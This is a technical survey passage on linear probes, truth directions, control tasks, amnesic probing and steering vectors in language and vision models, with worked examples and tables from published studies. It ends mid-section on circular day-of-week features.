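The truth of a statement is harder to probe for, because many other properties can coincide with truth in a particular dataset. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore made several sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They fitted probes to Llama-2's activations at the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, then tested the probes on other sets.

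Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but generalized less well in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Probes had more trouble with negation. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and finally aligned. One explanation is that early layers represent whether two things are closely associated. Paris and France are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. A probe that relied on association would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. When a probe is fitted to both kinds, association no longer predicts truth, and this training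 improved accuracy on other negated statements.

Truth also differs from how likely a text is. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and the probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some datasets where true statements tended to be less likely. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate truth from common belief.

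Marks and Tegmark compared two ways to choose a probe's direction. Logistic regression, the fitting procedure described above, finds a good separator. The alternative is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

In the earlier example with activations (u + v, v), let u be truth and v an unrelated feature. The difference of means, θ, points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth changes the activations. The best probe is (1, −1), because it cancels v. Multiplying θ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, computed within each class, makes the same correction. So the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In Marks and Tegmark's larger models, the two methods classified about equally well, but adding θ to the activations usually changed the model's true-or-false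 answers more.

In later work, Garg used only the letters and words in statements to predict whether they were true. This method was 97% to 99% accurate within the number comparisons, so probes fitted and tested there provide little evidence about truth. But its accuracy fell to 49% when it was transferred from numbers to Spanish translations, where the published probes reached 97%, which supports the earlier finding that probes transfer between topics.

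*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) confirmed that truth probes can fail on negated statements. Probes fitted to plain statements were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers they handled both kinds well. High accuracy on plain statements therefore doesn't show that a layer's probe will work on negated ones.

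*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers more kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. Linear probes transferred well between most of them, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that invert the usual expectation of honesty. Fitting one probe to all the domains restored strong performance. This suggests that a general direction exists but that probes fitted to a single domain often miss it. The cosine similarity between two domains' probes, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one domain to the other (R² = 0.98). Without this adjustment, the similarity would depend on the choice of coordinates.

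Researchers disagree about whether a single direction is enough to detect truth. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), some recent work finds a single direction that does as well as complex probes, while other studies report gains from small nonlinear probes or find truth spread over several dimensions. Paraphrases and typing errors can reduce the probes' accuracy.

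In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false, then recognizing whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on data of this kind. It quickly memorized individual facts, then much more slowly learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its loss further. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

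### Probes built from fillers and roles

Separate probes for related features may share parts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, represent a sentence as pairs of *fillers*, such as "nurse", and *roles*, such as "subject". Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the model's activations are approximately

h ≈ W·vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b

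where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long vector. Multiplying fillers by roles keeps track of who did what. Let "nurse" and "subject" both be (1, 0), and "pilot" and "object" both be (0, 1). If the nurse sees the pilot, the sum for the two nouns is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the pilot sees the nurse, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the two word vectors alone would give (1, 1) in both cases.

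Zhang and McCoy fit the vectors, W and b to a model's activations. They can then calculate a probe for any role j without training it:

1. Compute W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, to recover the matrix of pairs.
2. Multiply the matrix by a vector u_j chosen so that r_j·u_j = 1 and r_i·u_j = 0 for every other role. This leaves the filler in role j.
3. Take the dot product of the result with every known filler vector, and choose the highest score.

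All the steps before the final choice are linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. The table compares calculated and trained probes on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", for three models that turn sentences into vectors:

| Model | Subject, trained | Subject, calculated | Verb, trained | Verb, calculated | Object, trained | Object, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
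| ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Calculated probes also largely matched trained ones on three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, although the formula explained only 64% to 74% of the variation in their activations. Fitting the formula requires the subject, verb and object of each training sentence, so the method doesn't save any labeling. The main result is that one set of filler vectors works for several roles, so the probes for "nurse" as subject and "nurse" as object are related.

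In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found similar structure in Othello-GPT, with squares as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, for a total of 98,304 numbers. A probe that combines square vectors with color vectors reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 numbers. A standard low-rank compression of the 192 directions to about that size reached only 85% accuracy.

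The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbors among the vectors were also its neighbors on the board. Lee and colleagues show that the network's linear directions are related in a way that separate probes would not reveal, but they do not claim that the network itself multiplies squares by colors.

Filler–role structure can exist even where linear probes fail. Zhang and McCoy trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to reverse sequences of six numbers. A trained linear probe recovered the first number from the network's internal state only 58.7% of the time, and a calculated probe only 57.3%. Yet when they replaced that state with one computed from their filler–role formula, the network still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly. The formula compresses a matrix of 4,096 numbers into a state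 of 256, so a linear map may be unable to undo the compression even when the network's nonlinear steps can use the result.

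## Why an accurate probe may not show a linear representation

A linear probe can recover a feature that the network never uses. Suppose a layer's activations for two bits a and b are (a, b, ab). The exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, equals a + b − 2ab, so a probe with weights (1, 1, −2) computes it exactly. But the network may use ab only to detect when both bits are 1, and its later layers may never compute the exclusive-or. Linear probes could be perfectly accurate at this layer on all 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, because each function is a weighted sum of a, b, ab and a constant.

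Something similar seems to happen in language models. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a model that represents two features linearly will also represent their exclusive-or linearly, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Marks (2024) ran experiments to refute this, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, supported Shah.

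One explanation in the comments on the post is that the exclusive-or appears by accident. Suppose the model writes a along the direction v when b is 0 but along v + δ when b is 1, perhaps because the two features share some attention heads. If w is the direction for b, the activations are av + bw + abδ. As long as v, w and δ are linearly independent, a probe can recover ab, and therefore the exclusive-or, even if δ is small.

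The strength of the effect varies between models. In a different model, one commenter probed for whether "Alice" or "Bob" preceded a product review, whether the review was positive, and the exclusive-or of these two features. The probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the exclusive-or. If the four combinations of features a and b are equally common, a probe can reach 75% by computing "a or b", which requires no information about the product ab. A model also cannot represent every exclusive-or of its features, since 30 features already have about a billion of them.

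Accidental features of this kind can also cause probes for ordinary features to fail. If b is 0 throughout a probe's training data, a and the exclusive-or of a and b are identical, and the probe may rely on either. When b is 1, the exclusive-or is the opposite of a, so a probe that relies on it gives the wrong answer. Truth probes fitted to plain statements can similarly fail on negated ones. Marks saw this as a new way for probes to fail. A commenter replied that it is an ordinary spurious correlation, and that probes usually generalize because the more basic features vary more strongly.

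### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the labels itself instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The *control task* uses the same sentences but gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every context, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

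The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Linear probes are more selective, meaning that their accuracy drops more on random tags, but they still memorize a good deal. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably make the nonlinear probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

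A linear probe also reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The accuracies barely differ, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang therefore argue that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

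Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection. The same kind of linear probe scored about 76% on random tags with the untrained network and 65% with ELMo's second layer, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

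Researchers also design controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

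None of these controls would cast doubt on the exclusive-or probe at the start of this section, because it has three weights, memorizes nothing, and reads a quantity that is present in the activations.

### Random networks and linear readouts

Even a selective linear probe can succeed because the network computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them fits almost any label. Suppose the input is a single number x, and a layer has many ReLU neurons with random weights and biases. Each neuron's output bends at a random point. A weighted sum of the outputs can bend at all of these points, so with enough neurons it can approximate x², sin(x) or nearly any other smooth curve. A linear probe can therefore read these functions from an untrained layer.

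Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result. Suppose a feature z(x) equals the average of β(ω)·ψ_ω(x) over all possible random neurons ω, where ψ_ω(x) is a neuron's output and β(ω) is a fixed multiplier. A layer with d random neurons is a sample from this distribution. If the probe gives neuron i the weight β(ω_i)/d, its prediction is a sample average, with an expected squared error of at most

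K²R²/d

where K is the largest possible size of a neuron's output and R² is the average of β(ω)². Doubling the number of neurons halves the bound. For a complicated feature, R can be so large that no practical layer is wide enough. Whether real probes succeed for this reason is therefore an empirical question.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with what they call a *linear world model*. Let z̃ be the factors that generate the data, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The activations can be written as

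h(x) = W·z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where μ is a constant and ε is uncorrelated with the factors. The network is a linear world model of these factors to the extent that ε has little variance compared with W·z̃. This is much stronger than requiring an accurate probe, because the factors have to account for most of the variation in the activations. The paper proposes three tests:

- *Reverse predictivity* fits a linear map from the factors to the activations and measures the share of the activations' variance that it explains (the reverse R²). If two factors occupy two coordinates of a layer, and 18 other coordinates vary equally but independently of them, a probe can read the factors perfectly (a forward R² of 1), but the reverse R² is only 2/20, or 0.1.
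- *Spectral concentration* uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With 12 independent factors, it takes the top 12 components and averages the share of each one's variance that the factors explain linearly.
- *Out-of-distribution generalization* fits a probe under one set of conditions and tests it under another, such as a new visual style.

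With 12 factors, reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance that the top 12 principal components explain, so the paper also reports the score as a fraction of that maximum.

### Training the same readout with and without weight decay

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 random cosine functions and trained a ReLU network on the result, together with a linear readout that had to recover the factors. These are the results for a width of 1,024:

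| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the probe's training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe recovers the factors perfectly from all three networks, and a width of about 100 is enough for the random one. Only reverse R² clearly separates all three networks at this width. The random network does fairly well on the other two tests, though it did worse on them when it was narrower.

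If a factor produces only small changes in the activations, the readout needs large weights to recover it. Weight decay penalizes those weights, so it favors activations that vary more along the factors' directions. With weight decay, two principal components contained 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% for the random network. The trained network was still highly nonlinear in its input, so a nonlinear network can produce an almost perfectly linear representation. But this network was explicitly trained to recover these two factors, and few real networks have such an objective.

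### DINOv3 on cartoon scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, on scenes with four people and two animals. A program draws each scene in an underwater or western style from a list of numbers, so the 12 position coordinates are known exactly.

Linear probes predicted these coordinates from DINOv3's summary vector for each image with an average R² of 0.88. The coordinates in turn explained 18% of the variance in DINOv3's activations, compared with 2% for a network of the same design with random weights. In the underwater scenes, the variance explained was about a third of the attainable maximum for DINOv3 and a twentieth for the random network. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for DINOv3 and 0.03 for the random network.

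DINOv3's advantage over the random network in forward R² depends heavily on how one fits the probe. With a fixed ridge penalty, the random network scored 0.33. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's score rose to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91. The random network's activations have 14 to 29 times less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty discourages large weights.

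To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes to one style and applied them to the other. Using averages over DINOv3's image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the random network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the networks hardly changed, so they call the contribution of pretraining style-invariant. But the probes transferred rather poorly. With DINOv3's summary vector, they explained only 16% of the variation when transferred in one direction and 31% in the other, even after rescaling to suit the new style.

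A random network is also a weak baseline for these scenes. Probes fitted directly to small versions of the pictures had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than DINOv3's. The reverse R² for the pixels was 42% of its ceiling, compared with 31% for DINOv3's summary vector averaged over both styles. So DINOv3 has much more variance aligned with the positions than a random transformer does, but these two measures don't show that it has more than its input does.

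Results on other images were mixed. The table compares DINOv3's summary vector with that of random networks on three sets of simple object images and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling":

| Images | Forward R², DINOv3 | Forward R², random | Reverse R², DINOv3 | Reverse R², random | Share of ceiling, DINOv3 | Share of ceiling, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
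| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 11% | 74% |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 15% | 72% |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 53% | 42% |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 28% | 7% |

On the first two sets, the random networks look far more like linear world models than DINOv3 does. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that factors such as position and color account for much of the variation in these simple images, so a random network whose activations stay close to its input can score highly. The result also depends on how the factors are coded as numbers. In two of the six combinations of model and image set they tested, switching from one reasonable coding to another reversed which network had the higher reverse R².

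### Linear, but not dominant

A representation can be linear and still have a low reverse R². Suppose a layer represents 24 independent features along perpendicular directions, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. Twelve have a variance of 1 and the other twelve have a variance of 4. Testing only the weaker twelve gives a reverse R² of 12/60, or 0.2. The top 12 components contain 48/60 of the variance, or 0.8, so the result is a quarter of the ceiling. These figures are close to DINOv3's.

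Kutluozen and colleagues' tests mostly measure how much of the network's variation the chosen factors account for. They acknowledge that low scores rule out only a linear world model of those particular factors. They add that their variance-based tests can undervalue sparse or weak features, and that the tests also give low scores to a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve. They also don't expect a dozen factors picked by researchers to account for most of a general-purpose model's activations. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger models had higher forward R² but lower reverse R², as one would expect if larger models represent more things.

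A direction with little variance can also be important to the network, because small changes along it can have large effects if later weights multiply them enough. The paper's results therefore weaken the case for inferring that a feature is dominant because a probe for it is accurate, but they don't settle whether the feature is linear or whether the network uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues have not applied their tests to language models, though they suggest trying them on the published probes for Othello boards and for space and time.

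### Linear features that a linear probe misses

Conversely, a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Superposition can also cause a linear probe to fail even when the features are linear.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study what happens when features appear in new combinations. For a small example, put three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

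a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Let each feature's strength z_i be between 0 and 1, with at most two features active at once. The task is to decide whether z₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 appears with feature 2 but never with feature 3. If the activations are (x, y), the probe x + y/√3 then works perfectly:

| Active features | Seen in training? | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
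| 1 and 2 | Yes | z₁ |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | −z₃ |
| 1 and 3 | No | z₁ − z₃ |

When features 1 and 3 appear together with strengths of 1 and 0.8, the probe outputs 0.2, wrongly classifying feature 1 as weak. More varied training data would not solve the problem. When z₁ = 0.6 and one of the other features is at full strength, the activations are (0.1, 0.87) or (0.1, −0.87), and both should count as positive. Their midpoint, (0.1, 0), is feature 1 alone at a strength of 0.1, which should count as negative. No linear boundary can put both points on one side and their midpoint on the other. The nonlinear formula max(0, x + |y|/√3) gives z₁ correctly in every case.

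Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger simulations with up to 10,000 features. They compared probes with *sparse coding*, which searches separately for each activation vector h for strengths z that minimize

½‖h − Az‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

Here the columns of A are the feature directions, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, regardless of the number of features. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for linear probes, but was less accurate than they were when there were many more features. *Sparse autoencoders*, which train a small network to find the strengths in a single pass, had no consistent advantage over linear probes.

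The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks, sparse coding of activations from Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes on the same activations. These tasks don't withhold combinations of features, so they don't test the failure seen in the simulations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds them.

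### How many features a probe can read

Representing features linearly does not guarantee that linear probes can recover them, a separate property that Garg and colleagues call *linear accessibility*. If feature j has direction a_j and strength z_j, the probe b_i for feature i gives

b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over all other features j

For an accurate reading, b_i·a_i has to be close to 1 and the sum close to zero. Suppose at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1. If every b_i·a_j in the sum has magnitude below ε/k, the total interference is below ε. Using the same random direction to represent and read each feature satisfies this condition when the layer has roughly k²·log(m)/ε² dimensions, where m is the number of features. For fixed k and ε, the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width.

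Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes need at least on the order of k²·log(m/k)/log(k) dimensions for m features with k active at a time, so no arrangement of the features can do much better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear and nonlinear recovery for a million features with 100 active at a time. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, while a typical language model layer has 4,096.

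These figures are rough because they take the unknown constants in the formulas to be 1. The linear bound also requires every probe to work on every possible combination of features, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, interference mostly cancels, and its typical size is about √(k/d) for k active features in a layer of d dimensions. For 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.16. If features are either on or off and the threshold is 0.5, a probe would then be about 99.9% accurate on a balanced test. But running a million such probes on the same input would produce about 700 false positives, compared with the 100 features that are actually present. So a probe for one feature can be accurate even when linear probes can't recover the full set of active features from the layer.

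Garg and colleagues prove that making a linear probe more like a neuron, by adding a constant and an increasing nonlinearity, doesn't reduce the order of the number of dimensions required. Linear representation alone therefore doesn't ensure that single neurons in the next layer can read every feature, contrary to what Elhage and colleagues expected.

The direction a probe uses to read a feature can differ from the direction that represents the feature, and the two can even be almost perpendicular. Let c₁, c₂, …, p and q be mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose feature i has the direction c_i + 3p and the probe c_i + 3q. Each probe's dot product is 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with any other feature's, so every reading is exact. Yet the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its probe is only 0.1, while the directions of any two features have a similarity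 of 0.9. Garg and colleagues show that this can't happen if the readings are accurate and all the vectors have lengths close to 1, but fitting a probe for accuracy doesn't impose that condition on the lengths.

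## Interventions and features that do not lie along one direction

To find out whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers change the activations h partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and see what happens to the output. For a unit vector w, the two simplest changes are

h′ = h + αw
h′ = h − (w·h)w

Adding αw, known as *steering*, strengthens or weakens whatever w represents. The subtraction *projects out* the direction, so w·h′ is zero for every input.

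A change in the output after an intervention doesn't prove that the network used the feature, so interventions need controls, just as probes do. In the layer with activations (a, b, ab), the probe (1, 1, −2) computes the exclusive-or of a and b, which later layers may never use. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the activations for a = 1 and b = 0 from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.83, −0.17, 0.33). A later neuron that uses the third number to detect whether both bits are 1 now receives 0.33 instead of 0, so the output may change even if no later layer uses the exclusive-or.

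### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. For each property, they fitted a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because they were visible in the input.

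| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
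| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries well, but removing the information about those boundaries did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, and removing 738 random directions also ruins the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

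When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random removal did. The last layer may therefore make slight use of this information. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use it.

Another control tested whether the method removed too much. It gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

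Projecting out a probe's directions can do this even in the simple earlier example, where the activations are (u + v, v), u and v are independent, and the probe (1, −1) reads u. Projecting out (1, −1) leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to u + 2v. A new probe can still partly predict u from this component, so the method removes that direction too, which destroys v. Projecting out (1, 0), the direction in which u changes the activations, would have removed u and left v intact.

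*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method for removing a property from a model's representations with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with the original method, which would suggest that the model didn't use the property. This never happened with the newer methods, which also did better on the label control.

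### Pushing along a probe's direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether a probe's direction also changes behavior. They asked three language models 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and fitted a probe that predicted from the activations before the answer whether any of six attempts would be correct. They then steered the models along the probe's direction, toward "unknown". They looked in particular at *uncertain errors*, where the original answer was wrong and the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts. The table shows how many more of these questions the models declined to answer, in percentage points:

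| Direction | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Difference of means | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |

To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker matched the pushes along all directions so that each changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The probe's direction clearly affects behavior, since a matched push in a random direction did much less. But the models already declined most of the questions for which they had no correct answer. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to decline questions more than it represents an awareness of not knowing.

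For truthfulness, reading and steering favored clearly different directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each class. A large λ leaves the difference of means nearly unchanged, and a smaller λ corrects it more. The best probes ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time. But when used for steering, they shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did with the same side effect.

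In the example with activations (u + v, v), adding (1, −1) raises u by 2 but also lowers v by 1, while adding (1, 0) raises only u. The −1 component, which cancels v in the probe's output, therefore changes v when the same direction is used for steering.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. When the probing and steering texts matched, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The more stable finding is that the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

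Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. If h_A ≈ Mh_B + c, a probe w for model A becomes Mᵀw for model B. A steering direction instead needs a map from A to B. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probe, while transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Probes transferred better in 11 of 12 cases, although errors in the maps may account for part of the difference.

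### Measuring a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain how the direction that measures a concept is related to the one that changes it. A language model's last step compares the final activations h with a vector γ(y) for each word y and gives the word a probability proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). Therefore

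log[P("queen")/P("king")] = h·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and similar pairs all point the same way, their shared direction measures gender. Changing gender alone requires a direction whose dot product is positive with the one that measures gender and zero with those that measure every concept that can vary independently of it, such as language. In the two-dimensional example, (1, −1) measures u and (0, 1) measures v. The direction (1, 0) changes u alone because its dot product is 1 with (1, −1) and 0 with (0, 1).

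Training doesn't fix the angles between concept directions, so angles are not a reliable way to decide which concepts are independent. As with probe accuracy, an invertible change of coordinates can alter the angles without changing any of the model's probabilities. Yao and colleagues use this kind of freedom to classify versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations count as the same under each.

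Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a random word is French is little help in guessing its gender. If C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a suitable inner product is γᵀC⁻¹γ′, and the direction that changes a concept is C⁻¹ times the direction that measures it. In the example, suppose the word vectors are sums of (1, −1) and (0, 1) with independent strengths of variance 1. Then C has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and C⁻¹ turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), as required.

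For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. After the words "Long live the", adding the direction for female made "queen" the most likely next word and, at the highest strength, pushed "king" out of the top five. It raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of the capitalized "King" against "king".

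Park and colleagues' theory covers only the final activations and the output words, where the log-odds are linear in h by design, and not the intermediate layers, where researchers usually fit probes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also challenges the significance of the perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so finding that most pairs of concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence that the inner product captures their meaning. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not perpendicular, which is more informative.

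### When steering is unreliable

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about behavior and personality, such as whether the model prefers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun took 250 questions, subtracted Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for one answer from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. Braun then measured how far the vector shifted the log-odds toward the intended answer on 500 new questions, and how often it shifted them the wrong way.

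Two geometric measures predicted both outcomes. One is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). But the similarity to the average is 0.71 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so the same steering vector describes the second pair much less well. The other measure is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector:

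d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along the vector. Steering worked better and backfired less often when either measure was high.

For most sets, 150 pairs gave almost the same vector as 500, so too little data doesn't seem to explain the failures. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to work well on the same behaviors. So reliability seems to depend more on the behavior than on the prompts.

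Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction approximates the model's representation of a behavior well. That is plausible, but the measures would also be low if the model barely represented the behavior at all. Braun found that other linear directions completely separated the two answers even for behaviors that were hard to steer. But Braun tested this on the same 1,000 activations used to find the directions, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

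### Days of the week on a circle

Some features need more than one direction even when the model represents them clearly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months around another. In an idealized version, the days have these coordinates:

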